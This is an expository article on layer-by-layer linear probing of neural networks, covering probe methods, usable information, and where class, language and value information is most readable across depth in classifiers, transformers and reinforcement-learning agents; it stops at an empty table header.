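# Layer-by-layer probing: where reward-relevant information is easiest to read in a neural network, and why that depends on the architecture

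## What does a layer-by-layer probe measure?

Layer-by-layer probing measures how easily a quantity, such as the reward an agent is about to receive, can be recovered from each layer of a trained neural network. For each layer, a researcher fits a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the quantity from the numbers that layer produces. Plotting the probes' accuracy against depth gives a curve that is higher at layers where the quantity is easier to recover.

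Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared their probes to thermometers at many points of the network. Language researchers had the same idea at about the same time. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces their work back to two 2015 studies that used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Later researchers applied the method to agents that learn from reward, to look for rewards and predictions of future reward.

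### Layers, torso and heads

A neural network turns an input, a vector of numbers, into an output through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is relu(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's activation is the vector it outputs for a given input. Without the nonlinear functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, and a linear probe could never do better on a late layer than on the raw input.

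*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) describes the chess network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. The network's input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, which record the current position, the seven before it, and details such as castling rights. Twenty blocks of layers, called the torso, process this input in sequence, and each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. Two heads use the torso's output. The policy head gives a probability for every possible move, and the value head gives a single number, the expected outcome of the game. Because networks differ in length, studies often give a layer's position as relative depth, so block 10 of 20 is at 50%.

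From the second block on, AlphaZero's torso has the form

zˡ = relu(zˡ⁻¹ + g(zˡ⁻¹))

where zˡ is the activation after block l and g is the block's own computation. The added term zˡ⁻¹ is the residual connection. Because of it, a block adds to the content it receives and need not write everything afresh, so material from early blocks can survive to late ones with little effort. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use residual connections throughout, and the running sum these connections carry is the residual stream. A network without them has to rebuild at every layer whatever the later layers will need.

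### Training by labels and training by reward

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its predictions match the correct labels for the training inputs. The network's last step is usually a linear classifier, made up of one matrix multiplication followed by a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Training therefore directly pushes the final layer to represent the classes in a way that a linear classifier can separate. In earlier layers, as Alain and Bengio point out, any such separability arises only as a by-product.

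A reinforcement-learning agent gets no right answers. It observes a state of its environment, chooses an action according to its policy, receives a number called the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Training aims at a large total reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead counts as 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps ahead as 0.84. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward is left. The value of a state, and the action value of taking action a in that state, are expected returns:

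V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

E is the average over all random outcomes, assuming the agent follows its policy (for Q, from the step after a). Both quantities therefore depend on the policy as well as the world, so the same state can have a high value for a skilled agent and a low one for a clumsy agent.

Many agents have a head that estimates V or Q, though some output only actions. AlphaZero's value head learns to predict the result of a self-play game from a position in that game. Its policy head learns to match the move probabilities produced by a tree search that the same network guides.

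### Four kinds of target

Papers on agents often loosely call a probe's target "reward" or "value". Those terms can refer to at least four different things: the immediate reward, the value under the agent's own policy, an outside evaluation of the state, or a feature of the state on which reward depends.

A toy example shows how these quantities differ. An agent stands in a corridor, three steps from a door. It earns 1 on the step that takes it through the door and 0 on every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Its immediate reward is 0 whatever it does now. If its policy is to walk to the door, the value of its state is 0.9² = 0.81, and the action value of waiting one step before setting off is 0.9³ = 0.729. If its policy is to stand still forever, the value of the same state is 0. An engineer's route-finding program might rate the position at 0.81 in both cases, because it rates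 positions as if the agent will walk to the door. The distance to the door is 3 steps whatever the agent's policy.

Immediate reward is the easiest of these to obtain, because the environment provides it. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) fits a linear layer on frozen representations to predict the reward observed in a given state, and in some cases simplifies the task to a yes-or-no question. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) uses logistic regression to predict whether a reward occurs in a state, with 100,000 frames of recorded play, a fifth of them for evaluation. The 2022 paper justifies using reward as a stand-in for value because reward resembles value with a very small discount factor, and it treats success at predicting reward as a lower bound on how well a representation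 encodes value. Reward and value are identical when the discount factor γ is 0, but the lower bound is less certain. In the corridor, the reward is 0 at every step but the last, so a probe could predict it perfectly by detecting the door at close range, while value changes with every step.

To probe for value under the agent's own policy, researchers first have to estimate that value. Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, studied agents with an encoder, a stack of layers that turns pixels into features. They collected 10,000 state-action pairs with a finetuned agent, whose pretrained encoder had kept learning in the new task. On these pairs they trained an action-value function by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. They used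 the function's outputs as the probe's target.

They used the same action values to probe three encoders: the finetuned one, one they had frozen after pretraining on another task, and one with random weights. These values describe the expected return only of the agent with the finetuned encoder. Using them for all three is a sensible way to compare the encoders on one scale, but a poor score for the frozen encoder does not show how well an agent built on that encoder represents its own value.

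An outside evaluation comes from a source unconnected to the agent. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the total score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, assigns to a position from AlphaZero's activations. Among the test positions with the largest prediction errors, the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did in 12, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because Stockfish's search goes on to play it out. Accounting for the pending capture matters more in AlphaZero's network. So when a probe for an outside evaluation falls short of a perfect score, part of the shortfall may be due to a difference between that evaluation and the network's own, rather than to information missing from the network.

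Features of the state are often the cleanest targets for a probe. In one of the games that Arnold and Sha used, a block has to cross the screen and jump over an obstacle. The best policy is to jump when the block is exactly 14 pixels from the obstacle and to move right otherwise, so only the distance matters for reward. However, a linear function of distance alone rises or falls steadily, so it can separate near from far but can't single out 14 pixels. If a layer made distance readable and held nothing else, the best action and the action values behind it would still be hard to read with a linear probe.

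### The procedure, step by step

1. **Freeze the network.** The researcher stops training, so the weights no longer change, and blocks any learning signal from the probe back into the network.
2. **Record activations.** A fixed set of inputs goes through the network, and the researcher saves every layer's activation together with the target for each input. Saving pays off. With ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, Alain and Bengio could push about 100 images per second through the network but read about 6,000 per second from disk, and fitting a probe takes many passes over the data.
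3. **Fit one probe per layer.** The inputs, the target and the fitting method stay the same, and only the activations differ.
4. **Score each probe on held-out data.** McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 recorded games and removed duplicates. For continuous targets they then fitted on 100,000 positions, used 30,000 more to tune the fit and kept another 30,000 for the final score.
5. **Plot the scores against depth.** The result is the depth curve, and its best point is the peak.

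For a target that is a number, such as value, the probe is a linear regression:

ŷ = wᵀz + b

Here z is the activation at the layer being probed, w holds one weight per entry of z, b is a constant, and ŷ is the prediction of the target y. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimize the average of (ŷ − y)² over the fitting data. With 16,384 weights and 100,000 examples, a regression can easily fit noise, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. Choices like this penalty can change the shape of the curve.

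For a target that is a category, the probe is a linear classifier:

p = softmax(Wz + b)

The matrix W has one row per category, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Fitting usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the right category. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and Alain and Bengio give this as a reason to prefer linear probes to deeper ones. With two categories, the softmax reduces to σ(wᵀz + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). McGrath and colleagues instead fitted their two-category probes by minimising squared error.

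The usual score for a regression probe is R², computed on the held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the target. If the squared errors add up to a quarter of the target's spread around its mean, R² is 0.75. A probe that always predicts the mean gets 0, and one that does worse than that on new data gets a negative score. Some studies, including that of Arnold and Sha, plot the mean squared error, and then the peak is the lowest point of the curve. As long as every layer faces the same test set, the denominator above is the same for all of them, so both measures put the peak at the same layer. For two-category targets McGrath and colleagues used balanced data and rescaled accuracy to 2 × accuracy − 1, which gives coin-flipping 0 and a perfect probe 1.

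In Belinkov's formulation, a probe's score depends on the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the data that trained and tested the probe. This makes a single score of 0.6 hard to interpret. A depth curve holds all four fixed and varies only the layer, so the difference between two layers' scores is more informative about the network than either score alone. The difference is still correlational evidence, and the network may not use the information the probe finds.

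### Why scores can rise when information cannot

Information theory might seem to forbid a rising depth curve. The mutual information I(A; B) of two variables is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The data processing inequality concerns chains A → B → C in which C depends on A only through B, and it states that

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B)

A network is a chain of this sort. The target y is a fact about the input x, the first layer computes z¹ from x alone, the second computes z² from z¹ alone, and so on. Hence

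I(y; x) ≥ I(y; z¹) ≥ I(y; z²) ≥ …

No layer holds more information about the target than the input did, and each layer can only keep or lose what reached it. (The chain requires some care about where the probes go. At a point inside a residual block, content can travel round the probe along the residual connection and turn up again later. McGrath and colleagues number their layers at the places where the connection rejoins the block, and there the inequality applies.)

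Alain and Bengio found that probes predicted the labels better at deeper layers of their image classifiers, even though layers can't add information about the input. They explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same photograph's data printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a network's layers can rearrange the information they receive until the linear classifier at the end can extract it.

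Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. They fix a set of predictors that a limited reader may use, for instance all linear ones. Let L(y | z) be the smallest average loss, measured as −log of the probability given to the true y, that any predictor in the set achieves when it sees z. Let L(y) be the smallest loss it achieves without seeing z. The information in z about y that this reader can use is the difference:

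I(z → y) = L(y) − L(y | z)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if the set contains every possible function, and the data processing inequality then holds, but it can fail if the set is smaller. In the paper's example, a reader with unlimited computing power learns as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text. An ordinary reader learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts the message, so decryption increases the information that reader can use.

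*Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a feature computed from an input can carry more usable information than the input itself, because the computation makes existing information easier to use without adding any. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can also have high total information but low usable information, if it encodes a quantity in a highly nonlinear form. So when a depth curve falls after its peak, later layers may have discarded the information, or they may still hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

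The link to R² is exact, and short enough to derive. Suppose the reader must predict y with a bell curve of variance ½, centred on a linear function of z. The −log probability of the true y is then (y − ŷ)² plus a constant. Without z, the best centre is the mean of y, and the average loss is the variance of y plus the constant. With z, it is the mean squared error of the best linear regression plus the same constant. The constants cancel in the difference, and what remains is

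I(z → y) = Var(y) − mean squared error = R² × Var(y)

Plotting R² against depth shows, up to a fixed factor and sampling error, how much information a linear reader can use at each layer. This quantity is also easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors as long as a layer's activation. For a linear reader with bounded weights and data, Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

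### A worked example: two signs and their product

Suppose the input is two independent signs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is their product, y = x₁x₂. We can think of y as an agent's immediate reward, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ.

A linear probe on the input predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Its predictions for the two inputs where the signs agree add up to 2b, because the weighted terms cancel, and so do its predictions for the two inputs where the signs differ. No choice of weights can therefore make the average prediction higher for agreement than for disagreement, and the best probe predicts the mean, 0, every time. Its mean squared error is 1, which equals the variance of the target, so R² = 0.

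Now add a hidden layer with two units, h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(−x₁ − x₂).

| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The last column matches the target in every row, so a linear probe on the hidden layer with both weights equal to 1 and b = −1 achieves R² = 1.

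The same step reduced the total information. The input has four equally likely forms, or 2 bits. The hidden layer has three: (2, 0) and (0, 2) with probability ¼ each, and (0, 0) with probability ½, or 1.5 bits. The lost half bit recorded which sign was positive when the two differed. The input and the hidden layer both hold the full 1 bit about the target, but a linear probe can read it only from the hidden layer. A second hidden layer could keep the target linearly readable or make it unreadable to a linear probe again, depending on its weights.

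With the same network and inputs, the peak moves from the hidden layer to the input if the probe has to predict x₁ alone instead of the product. A linear probe on the input recovers x₁ exactly, so R² = 1. On the hidden layer, the best linear prediction is (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals (x₁ + x₂)/2. This prediction is correct when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ, so the mean squared error is ½ and R² drops to 0.5. The curve also depends on the type of probe. A probe that can multiply its inputs together recovers the product directly from x₁ and x₂, so its R² for the product is 1 at every depth.

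## Where does the peak fall in classifiers and pretrained transformers?

In a network trained to sort images into classes, a probe for those classes usually does best at or near the last layer. In a model trained for general use, such as a language model, the peak is often in the middle or a little past it. Most of the difference seems to come from the training loss, which pushes the last layer towards one particular target that may differ from the probe's.

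### In classifiers, probe error falls towards the last layer

Alain and Bengio started with a small network for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, followed by two ordinary layers. They fitted probes before and after every step, including each relu and each pooling step, which merges neighbouring positions. In the trained network, the probes' test error fell at every step except one, where it rose slightly.

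The error also fell from layer to layer before any training. With random weights in every layer, it went from 8% to 2%, and the first relu had the biggest effect. When a relu is applied to enough random mixtures of pixels, some of the results will help to separate the digits, much as two well-chosen relus separated equal signs from unequal ones in the worked example above. So a falling error curve doesn't show that training caused the fall, and an untrained network is a useful baseline.

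ResNet-50 is a harder case. It has 16 residual blocks and chooses among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A probe on the input got 99% of the validation images wrong, hardly better than the 99.9% expected from guessing. A probe after the last block got 31% wrong. In between, the error fell almost steadily:

| Blocks | Channels | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
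|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A ResNet activation is a grid of positions with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole grid, so the probe after block 1 received 256 numbers and the probe after block 16 received 2,048. Having more numbers gives a probe an advantage, but this can't explain most of the improvement between those blocks. The number of channels is constant within each row of the table, and the drops within rows account for 0.53 of the 0.63 total drop. The number of channels may explain the very poor score at the input, where pooling leaves only three numbers, one for each colour.

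Probe error also fell smoothly with depth in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, after two weeks of training. Some of its layers output hundreds of thousands of numbers, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 of them. They admit that this is unfair, since one probe might get 1,000 of 4,000 numbers and another 1,000 of 426,320. Still, 13 of the 17 probed places had more than 100,000 numbers, and the error fell smoothly even though the trimming method was very different from the one they used for ResNet-50.

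Alain and Bengio explain earlier separability as a by-product of the pressure on the last layer. This accounts for the position of the peak better than for the steady fall in probe error before it, because the loss would also allow a network to leave the classes tangled until the last few layers and separate them there. They call the regularity surprising and suggest that networks build their representations in a somewhat "greedy" way, with each layer doing what it can towards the final goal, but they leave the cause for later work.

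### Broad categories saturate before narrow ones

Even in a classifier, the layer where probe accuracy peaks depends on the target. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) used 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes to fit two sets of linear probes to ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. One set classified images as animals or objects, and the other predicted the exact class. Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth for both, but the animal probes peaked around layer 124, at a relative depth of about 82%, while the class probes peaked only after layer 151. In a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, accuracy on the same two targets levelled off around blocks 11 and 18.

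The animal curve has no real peak. It stays level after layer 124, so a researcher who reports its single highest point is choosing more or less by chance among nearly equal layers.

The plateau has a geometric explanation. As Doimo describes it, the classification loss pushes the images of each class towards their own corner of a high-dimensional shape, where the coordinate for that class is 1 and all the others are 0. Adding up the coordinates of the animal classes is then a linear probe that gives about 1 for every animal and about 0 for every object. The same method works for any grouping of the classes at the last layer. A property that varies within a class, such as which way a dog is facing, is not guaranteed to stay linearly readable, because training rewards the network for moving all dogs to the same corner.

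Doimo also measured what share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours, by distance between activations, belong to its own class. In ResNet-152 this share was about 0.2 at layer 145, 0.5 at layer 148, 0.7 at layer 151 and 0.83 at layer 153. The linear probes had been improving steadily for a hundred layers before this jump. A probe is trained with labels, so it can find the few directions that separate the classes even when differences in background or lighting dominate the distances between images. Being linearly readable is therefore a weaker condition than being grouped together, and the two measures can give very different depth curves for the same network.

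The neighbour measure follows yet another pattern in Image GPT, a transformer trained without labels to generate images piece by piece. The share of same-class neighbours rose to 0.35 around layer 20, in the middle part of the network, then fell to 0 by the last layer. By comparison, AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier trained with labels, reached 0.37 at its output.

### Why the last layer loses in language models

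Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. By Alain and Bengio's argument, the next token should be easiest to read at the last layer. Suppose a probe is instead trained to detect whether a film review is favourable. After the words "I saw it at the", the next token is probably "cinema" whatever the reviewer thought of the film. Training therefore doesn't directly push the final layer to keep the reviewer's opinion easy to read at that point, though earlier layers may have computed it.

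Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which scores vectors representing whole texts. The models included Pythia and Llama3, which are autoregressive transformers; Mamba, which processes text with recurrence instead of attention; and BERT, a transformer that sees the whole text at once and learns to fill in masked words. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The best layer was often around the middle, and the average score improved by 2% to 16% in absolute terms.

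Only some of these scores come from probes. Ten of the 32 tasks are ordinary classification. The others test, for instance, whether texts on the same subject form clusters, or whether the distance between two sentences matches human ratings of their similarity. These tasks compare the vectors directly, without fitted weights to pick out the useful directions. The ResNet-152 results show that distances can poorly reflect a property that a linear probe reads well, so the gains might be smaller on probing tasks alone.

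Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of the middle layers by compression. For each text, they take the vectors of its tokens at one layer and work out what share pᵢ of their total squared length lies along each of the main perpendicular directions. The entropy of these shares is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S is 0 if all the token vectors point the same way and log 50 if they spread evenly over 50 directions. A low value means that a few directions dominate, which Skean and colleagues treat as strong compression. In Pythia, S dips sharply in the middle of the network. They argue that the middle layers have thrown out low-level noise but kept enough of the text's meaning, while the last layer has become too specialized in predicting tokens.

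Several results support at least part of this account. The dip deepens during training and is more pronounced in larger Pythia models. When Skean and colleagues replaced some tokens in a text with repeats of others from it, entropy fell most in the middle layers, as expected if those layers discard redundant material. Measures of this kind also correlated strongly with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there is only one average score per layer and both quantities change gradually with depth, so a strong correlation is easy to get.

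Intermediate layers beat the last layer in both BERT and Mamba, even though BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's entropy curve is fairly flat, so an intermediate peak doesn't require a dip in entropy. The other half of the explanation, that the last layer specializes in the training task, applies to all of these models, including BERT, because filling in masked words is also a specialized task.

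### How much of the gain comes from choosing the best layer afterwards?

Comparing the last layer with the best of the others favours the others because there are more of them. Pinto (2025), in *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, shows how large this effect can be. Pinto tested every layer of five pretrained networks that turn molecules into vectors on 22 tasks, such as predicting toxicity. The predictor was TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data, rather than a linear probe. An intermediate layer beat the last in 81% of network-task pairs, with an average gain of 5.4%.

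The five networks have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. If the layers of a network differed only by luck, the last layer would score best one time in 12 in the 12-layer network, one time in 4 in the 4-layer network, and so on. An intermediate layer would then score best in about 84% of pairings, so the reported 81% is no evidence on its own that the last layer is worse. Pinto found the largest average gains in the two deepest networks and no depth that was best in general, but luck would produce both patterns too. The gains may still be real, since some reached 28.6%, but showing this would require choosing a layer on one set of data and scoring it on another.

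This objection applies less to the language results. Skean and colleagues averaged over 32 tasks, which removes much of the effect of chance. The best layers they found also cluster in the same region of different models, whereas layers that came out best by chance would be scattered.

### The best place inside a block

Most layer-by-layer studies take one activation per transformer block. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) also probed activations inside the blocks, scoring more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and 9 language models.

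A standard block updates the residual stream x in two steps:

r = x + Attention(N₁(x))

x′ = r + W₂ σ(W₁ N₂(r))

Attention moves information between tokens. The second step, the feedforward part, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector with the matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function σ, and shrinks the result back with W₂. N₁ and N₂ are normalizations, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size. Odonnat and colleagues probed the output of each of the eight operations: the two normalizations, the attention, the two additions, the two matrix multiplications and σ. They averaged each output over the tokens to get one vector per image or text. Their baseline was the usual choice, the residual stream x′ after the last block.

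The language models were Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3, in three sizes each, tested on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The best place to probe was the output of the second normalization, N₂, in eight of the nine models, and the residual stream x′ was never the best. The table gives each family's average gain over the baseline, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Family | Best depth for N₂ | x′ at 60% depth | N₂ at 60% depth | Best place of all |
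|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | about 70% | +0.5 | +2.8 | +3.4 |
| Llama3 | about 50% | +0.3 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Gemma3 | about 50% | +0.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |

Moving the probe back to 60% depth on the residual stream gains about half a point on average, though the smallest Llama3 model loses 1.1 points. Moving to N₂ at the same depth gains about 2.4 points. Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% after seeing where the peaks of these nine models fell, which partly explains why the rule works on them. But the rule uses the same depth and place for all nine models, so luck can explain little of its success.

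The three families have very similar designs, but their best depths differ by about 20 percentage points, so the broad type of architecture is unlikely to explain the difference. Training is one possible explanation, since the Qwen3 models had been further trained for step-by-step reasoning, whereas the Gemma3 models had only been pretrained.

N₂ does little more than divide each token's vector by its size and multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, so it adds no information to what r already holds. Its success may instead come from its effect on the average over tokens. If a few tokens have very large vectors, they dominate the average of the raw residual stream, and normalizing first gives every token a similar weight.

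The fitting procedure may also contribute. The benchmark fits each language probe on only 8 to 16 examples per label and penalizes large weights. This penalty handicaps useful features with small values, because the probe needs large weights to use them. In their vision experiments, Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every feature to unit variance before fitting. Doing the same with the language models would show how much of N₂'s advantage comes from the scale of its features.

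This result also bears on the compression account. Skean and colleagues found that entropy drops sharply after the residual additions, and that the outputs of the normalization before attention are much less compressed. If compression itself made a vector more useful, the residual stream should outperform its normalized version, but in Odonnat and colleagues' models the normalized version performs better. The comparison is loose because the two groups studied mostly different models, but it suggests that low entropy can come from a few oversized vectors, without any useful selection of content.

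In the vision models, the best place to probe was instead usually the output of σ in the feedforward part. It came first in 64.8% of 270 pairings of a model with a dataset, compared with 9.3% for N₂ and 5.9% for the residual stream. The best depth was most often the last block, and probing σ there beat the baseline in 63.7% of pairings. But in ViT-B, the smallest of the supervised vision transformers, doing so reduced average accuracy over 18 datasets from 61.8% to 55.2%. The σ output of earlier blocks in ViT-B often beat the baseline, so accuracy from probing σ in this model peaks before the last block and then falls steeply.

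The output of σ is also wider than the residual stream, often by a factor of four, which gives a linear probe more features to use. To check whether width explains the gain, Odonnat and colleagues probed the output of W₁, which has the same width, and found that it did worse than the baseline. This rules out width alone, but the test is limited because W₁ is a linear map. Even with averaging over tokens, a linear probe on its output can't read anything that a linear probe on N₂ couldn't. A wide layer with random weights and a nonlinear function would be a better comparison, given the MNIST results with random layers.

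### Unfamiliar data moves the peak earlier

Odonnat and colleagues ranked their 18 image datasets by difficulty, measured by how badly the baseline probes did on average across all 15 models. The harder the dataset, the more probing elsewhere in the model could improve accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87). For the large version of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, probing at the best place raised accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings. Part of this pattern arises because a probe that is already 99% accurate can't improve by 8 points.

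A second test avoids some of that difficulty by changing one thing at a time. Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and scored them on test photographs with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption got worse, the gain grew and the best depth moved towards the input. They link this to earlier findings on late layers, including the "tunnel effect", in which a classifier's last layers compress classes that are already separable and so do worse on unfamiliar data.

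Their finetuning experiment comes closest to showing a cause. They took ViT-B, pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21K, and fitted probes at every layer for four datasets: Flowers102, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with heavily altered contrast, and CIFAR-10 with heavy speckle noise. Then they finetuned all the model's weights on each dataset and probed the model again.

Before finetuning, the last layer did well on the datasets close to the pretraining images, but on the more distant ones probe accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. After finetuning, accuracy rose through to the final layers on all four datasets. The architecture, images and labels were the same before and after. Only the weights had changed, because finetuning trained the last layer to predict the same classes as the probes. This is what Alain and Bengio's explanation predicts.

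The experiment covers one small model and four datasets, three of which are versions of CIFAR-10. Odonnat and colleagues used accuracy after finetuning, which ranged from 99.15% on the flowers to 89.58% on the speckled images, as a rough measure of distance from the pretraining data. But speckle noise also destroys detail, which makes even a familiar image harder to classify. The change from hump to rise doesn't depend on this ranking, so it is the more reliable of the two findings.

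More pretraining seems to have the opposite effect to unfamiliar data. Probing at the best place reduced the error by 15.7% for the supervised vision transformers, which were pretrained on about 0.25 trillion image patches, but by only 7.6% for DINOv3 (the successor of DINOv2), which was pretrained on about 3.9 trillion. A model that has seen more images has probably seen some that resemble the new ones. However, the families also differ in training method and data quality, and Odonnat and colleagues caution that the pattern is observational. Model size within a family made no significant difference.

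### The disagreement over vision transformers

Skean and colleagues also probed five vision transformers on ImageNet-1k. In four of them, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer: ViT, trained on labels; BEiT and MAE, trained to fill in masked patches; and DINOv2. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image, just as a language model predicts the next token. Its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes the intermediate peak in both images and text.

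Odonnat and colleagues found peaks at intermediate layers in vision transformers that are not autoregressive, including DINOv2 and supervised ViT. They also cite two supporting papers from 2025. Bolya and colleagues found the best features at intermediate layers of contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. Uselis and Oh found a similar pattern in ViT, especially on data unlike the training data.

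Differences between the datasets explain much of the conflict. ImageNet-21K, the usual training set for supervised vision transformers, contains ImageNet-1k, so Skean and colleagues tested ViT on images about as familiar as possible. Odonnat and colleagues also find little to gain from earlier layers on familiar images. The humps appear on drawings and noisy photographs, which Skean and colleagues did not probe. On this reading, both sets of measurements are right, and we can't infer from a rising curve on ImageNet what the same model's curve would look like on other images.

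The claim about autoregression is harder to defend. BERT is not autoregressive, yet in Skean and colleagues' own results its best layer comes before the last. Odonnat and colleagues tested four model families, including AIMv2, the successor of AIM. Among the large versions, AIMv2 gained 1.8 points on average from probing at the best place, compared with 4.4 for supervised ViT and 2.4 for DINOv2. If autoregression were the main cause, AIMv2 should have gained the most. This may not be a fair test, however, because AIMv2 predicts patches in a separate decoder, and Odonnat and colleagues probed only the part before it. The layers that specialize in prediction may be in that decoder. The gains also combine the choice of layer with the choice of place inside a block, so they don't cleanly measure where the peak falls.

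Another difference is the probes' input. ViT and DINOv2 add a "class token" to the patches of each image, and a supervised ViT classifies the image from this token. Odonnat and colleagues left it out and averaged the patches, partly because AIMv2 has no such token. The training loss affects the last block's patches only indirectly, if at all, so they could easily be worse for classification than the patches a few blocks earlier. Doimo probed the class token of a vision transformer on ImageNet classes and reported a curve that levels off without a later fall. This result fits both explanations, because the probe used the class token and the images were familiar.

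To separate the two explanations, researchers could probe the residual stream of one supervised ViT on both ImageNet-1k and Quickdraw, once using the class token and once using the average of the patches. They would choose the best layer on data held out from the final test. If unfamiliar data causes the hump, it should appear on Quickdraw with both kinds of probe and on ImageNet with neither. If the missing class token causes it, probing the class token should remove the hump on both datasets. AIM and MAE differ in too many ways besides their training objective for their curves to settle the role of autoregression. That would require training two transformers of the same design on the same images, one to predict the next patch and one to fill in masked patches, and comparing their curves.

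## Where is value readable in agents trained from pixels?

In small image encoders trained by reward, value tends to become easier to read with depth, much as classes do in a classifier. In a larger encoder trained on ImageNet labels, value is easiest to read in layers before the last one. Both results are from Arnold and Sha, who probed for action values layer by layer. Most other researchers who have probed agents of this kind chose different targets, such as the position of a ball, or looked at a single layer.

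In agents with a value head, value should be easiest to read in late layers, for the same reason that classes are in classifiers. If the head is linear, the agent's own value estimate is a linear function of the last layer, so a probe for it would reach R² = 1 there even if the estimate were badly wrong. Probe results are therefore more informative for earlier layers and for values estimated independently of the head.

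### Three testbeds

Arnold and Sha used three groups of tasks to study when an agent facing a new task should freeze its pretrained encoder and when it should keep training the encoder.

In MSR Jump, the game described earlier, a block crosses the screen and jumps over an obstacle. The agent learned 70 versions with the obstacle in different places, then moved on to 70 new versions with the obstacle shifted by two pixels in each direction.

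DeepMind Control is a collection of simulated robots. The agent's input is a stack of the last three images. Each agent learned one task and then a harder one with the same robot. Walker, a two-legged robot, had to walk and then run. Cartpole had to keep a pole balanced and then swing it up from a hanging position, and Hopper had to stand and then hop.

In Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, the agent had to reach a given point using a camera, GPS and a compass. Its encoder was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The scenes came from the Gibson and Matterport3D datasets.

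Arnold and Sha used broadly the same probing procedure throughout. They reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation with principal component analysis (PCA), usually keeping 50 numbers. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the action values of 10,000 state-action pairs from these numbers and the action. They probed the random, frozen and finetuned encoders described earlier, except the finetuned one on Habitat.

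| | MSR Jump | DeepMind Control | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
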